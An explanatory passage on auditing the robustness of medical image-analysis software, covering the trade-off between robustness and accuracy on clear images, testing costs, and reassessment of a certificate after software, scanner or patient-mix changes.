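Making a system more robust can make it worse at its ordinary work. Suppose the wrist software finds 97% of fractures in clear images but only 85% in noisy ones. After the developer retrains it on noisy images, it finds 93% in noisy images, which meets the 90% limit, but only 95% in clear ones.

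If one X-ray in ten is noisy, the retrained software finds 94.8% of all fractures, while the original finds 95.8%. By requiring robustness, the hospital would miss ten more fractures in every thousand. The retrained software finds more fractures overall only if more than a fifth of the images are noisy. Even below that share, the hospital might prefer it, for instance if the noisy scanner serves a clinic where no radiologist is on hand to catch mistakes.

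Under the 43 requirements, the auditor must identify such trade-offs and compare the system before and after the change. The auditor should not decide whether a trade-off is worth making, since that depends on the patients and on who else reads the images.

Testing also costs money, because each new condition, such as blur or a different scanner, needs its own test. When an auditor can't afford them all, Owotogbe and colleagues want the conclusion to cover only what the auditor tested. A small firm may then end up with a much narrower audit than a large one, even if its product is just as robust.

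### A fixed certificate for a changing system

The claim about the wrist software applies to version 2. If the supplier retrains the model every month, a strict reading of that claim would make the audit worthless within weeks, much as requirements for car perception go out of date after an update. One respondent described robustness as a "living process", but another cautioned against reassessing after every minor change. The final list includes reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes.

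Someone then has to decide which changes are important, and the supplier has an interest in calling them minor. The auditor could keep a secret set of X-rays, run every new version on it automatically, and order a full audit if the score falls below an agreed level. This would be cheap, but the auditor would have to replace the X-rays from time to time, because a supplier that sees enough scores can gradually tune its software to that set. The European standards body ETSI has a specification for continuous auditing, in which checks continue while a system is in use.

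Checking each version would still miss changes outside the software. If the hospital replaces its scanner or starts treating more children, the old result may no longer apply, and the supplier may not know. The hospital would have to report such changes, so the certificate needs to list which ones to report and name the person responsible.
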